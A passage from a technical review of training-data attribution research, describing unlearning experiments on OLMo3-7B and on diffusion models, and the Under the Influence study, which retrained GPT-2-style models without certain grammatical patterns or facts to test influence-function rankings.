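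| Test | Extra loss of accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly identified more important documents for one of the four tests. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting the selected ones. A later version of the paper reports that the selective damage also appears in two other open models, though the map differs between training collections.

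The comparison also tests the rankings within each topic better than it tests the map. Both sets of documents come from the same topic, so comparing them can't show that literature matters more to SocialIQA than, say, industrial topics do. Nobody retrained OLMo3-7B without the documents, so we don't know whether forgetting them has the same effect as never having seen them. The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a fifth of one pretraining run by the estimate above.

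Unlearning may not be equivalent to retraining. Ai2, which develops OLMo, reports that Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach studied an earlier OLMo model and found that facts which appear more often in the pretraining data are harder to remove. They also found that a model can seem to have forgotten a fact by one measure but not by another, and that these disagreements get worse in larger models. If a test score does not fall after documents are unlearned, the documents may not have contributed to it, or the unlearning may have failed.

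*GUDA* compares unlearning with retraining for groups of images in diffusion models. The researchers trained one model on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten more models that each lacked one class. They also made ten copies of the full model and had each copy unlearn a different class. For 2,048 generated images, they used a standard lower bound on the log-likelihood to measure how much less likely each image became when a class was removed. Unlearning picked the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7% of the images. A simple measure of visual similarity did so for 66.2%, and chance would give 10%. Unlearning took two hours in total, while retraining took 208.

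Agreement on the rest of the ranking was much weaker, with an average rank correlation of 0.27. Retraining noise could partly explain this, since each class had only one retrained model. Using a different unlearning method reduced agreement on the top class to 61.9%.

In a second experiment, with 16 artistic styles in Stable Diffusion, unlearning matched the reference's top style for 45.6% of the images. But the reference models were fine-tuned from the same version of Stable Diffusion, because training them from scratch would have taken too much computing. Both the reference and the unlearned models therefore retained whatever Stable Diffusion had already learned about a style.

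### Removing one property from the whole corpus

Retraining once without all the examples that share a property also saves runs. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used this to test whether the training examples that influence functions rank highest are related to the query. They pretrained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that had a certain property. The property was either one of four grammatical patterns or a fact that links two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property.

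Removing the data usually had a clear effect on the model's grammar. For example, the model trained on all the data chose correctly between sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore" 86% of the time. When it was trained without the relevant sentences, this fell to 54%, close to chance.

The share of the top ten sentences that had the right property varied widely. With the best attribution method, it was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", at most 51% for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts it was at most 35%, which is still far above chance because very few of the roughly five million sentences scored mention both entities. But an ordinary keyword search found sentences with reflexives every time.

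These shares come from ranking sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct query and on an incorrect version of it. Someone explaining an ordinary output has no incorrect version to compare it with. Ranking by influence on the correct query alone gave similar results for facts and two of the patterns, but was not enough for reflexives or for words like "anymore".

A highly ranked sentence without the property may still influence the model. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top-ranked sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, but these sentences might still teach the model which answers are common. Chang and colleagues saw a similar difference in their larger model, where keyword search was better than their gradient-based method at finding passages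 that state a fact. They point out that passages that don't state the fact can also influence the prediction. Testing whether the unexpected sentences matter would require removing them too and retraining.

The experiment also used only one seed, which is a particular problem for facts. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model correctly answered 261 that the filtered model got wrong. The full model's accuracy was only 3.2 points higher, or about 103 facts, so the filtered model must have correctly answered about 158 that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of these to the removal of competing answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for example, the model is less likely to give it as the capital of another country. But retraining noise would also produce differences in both directions, so it may account for many of the 261. Training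 both models again with a second seed would show how many of the differences persist.
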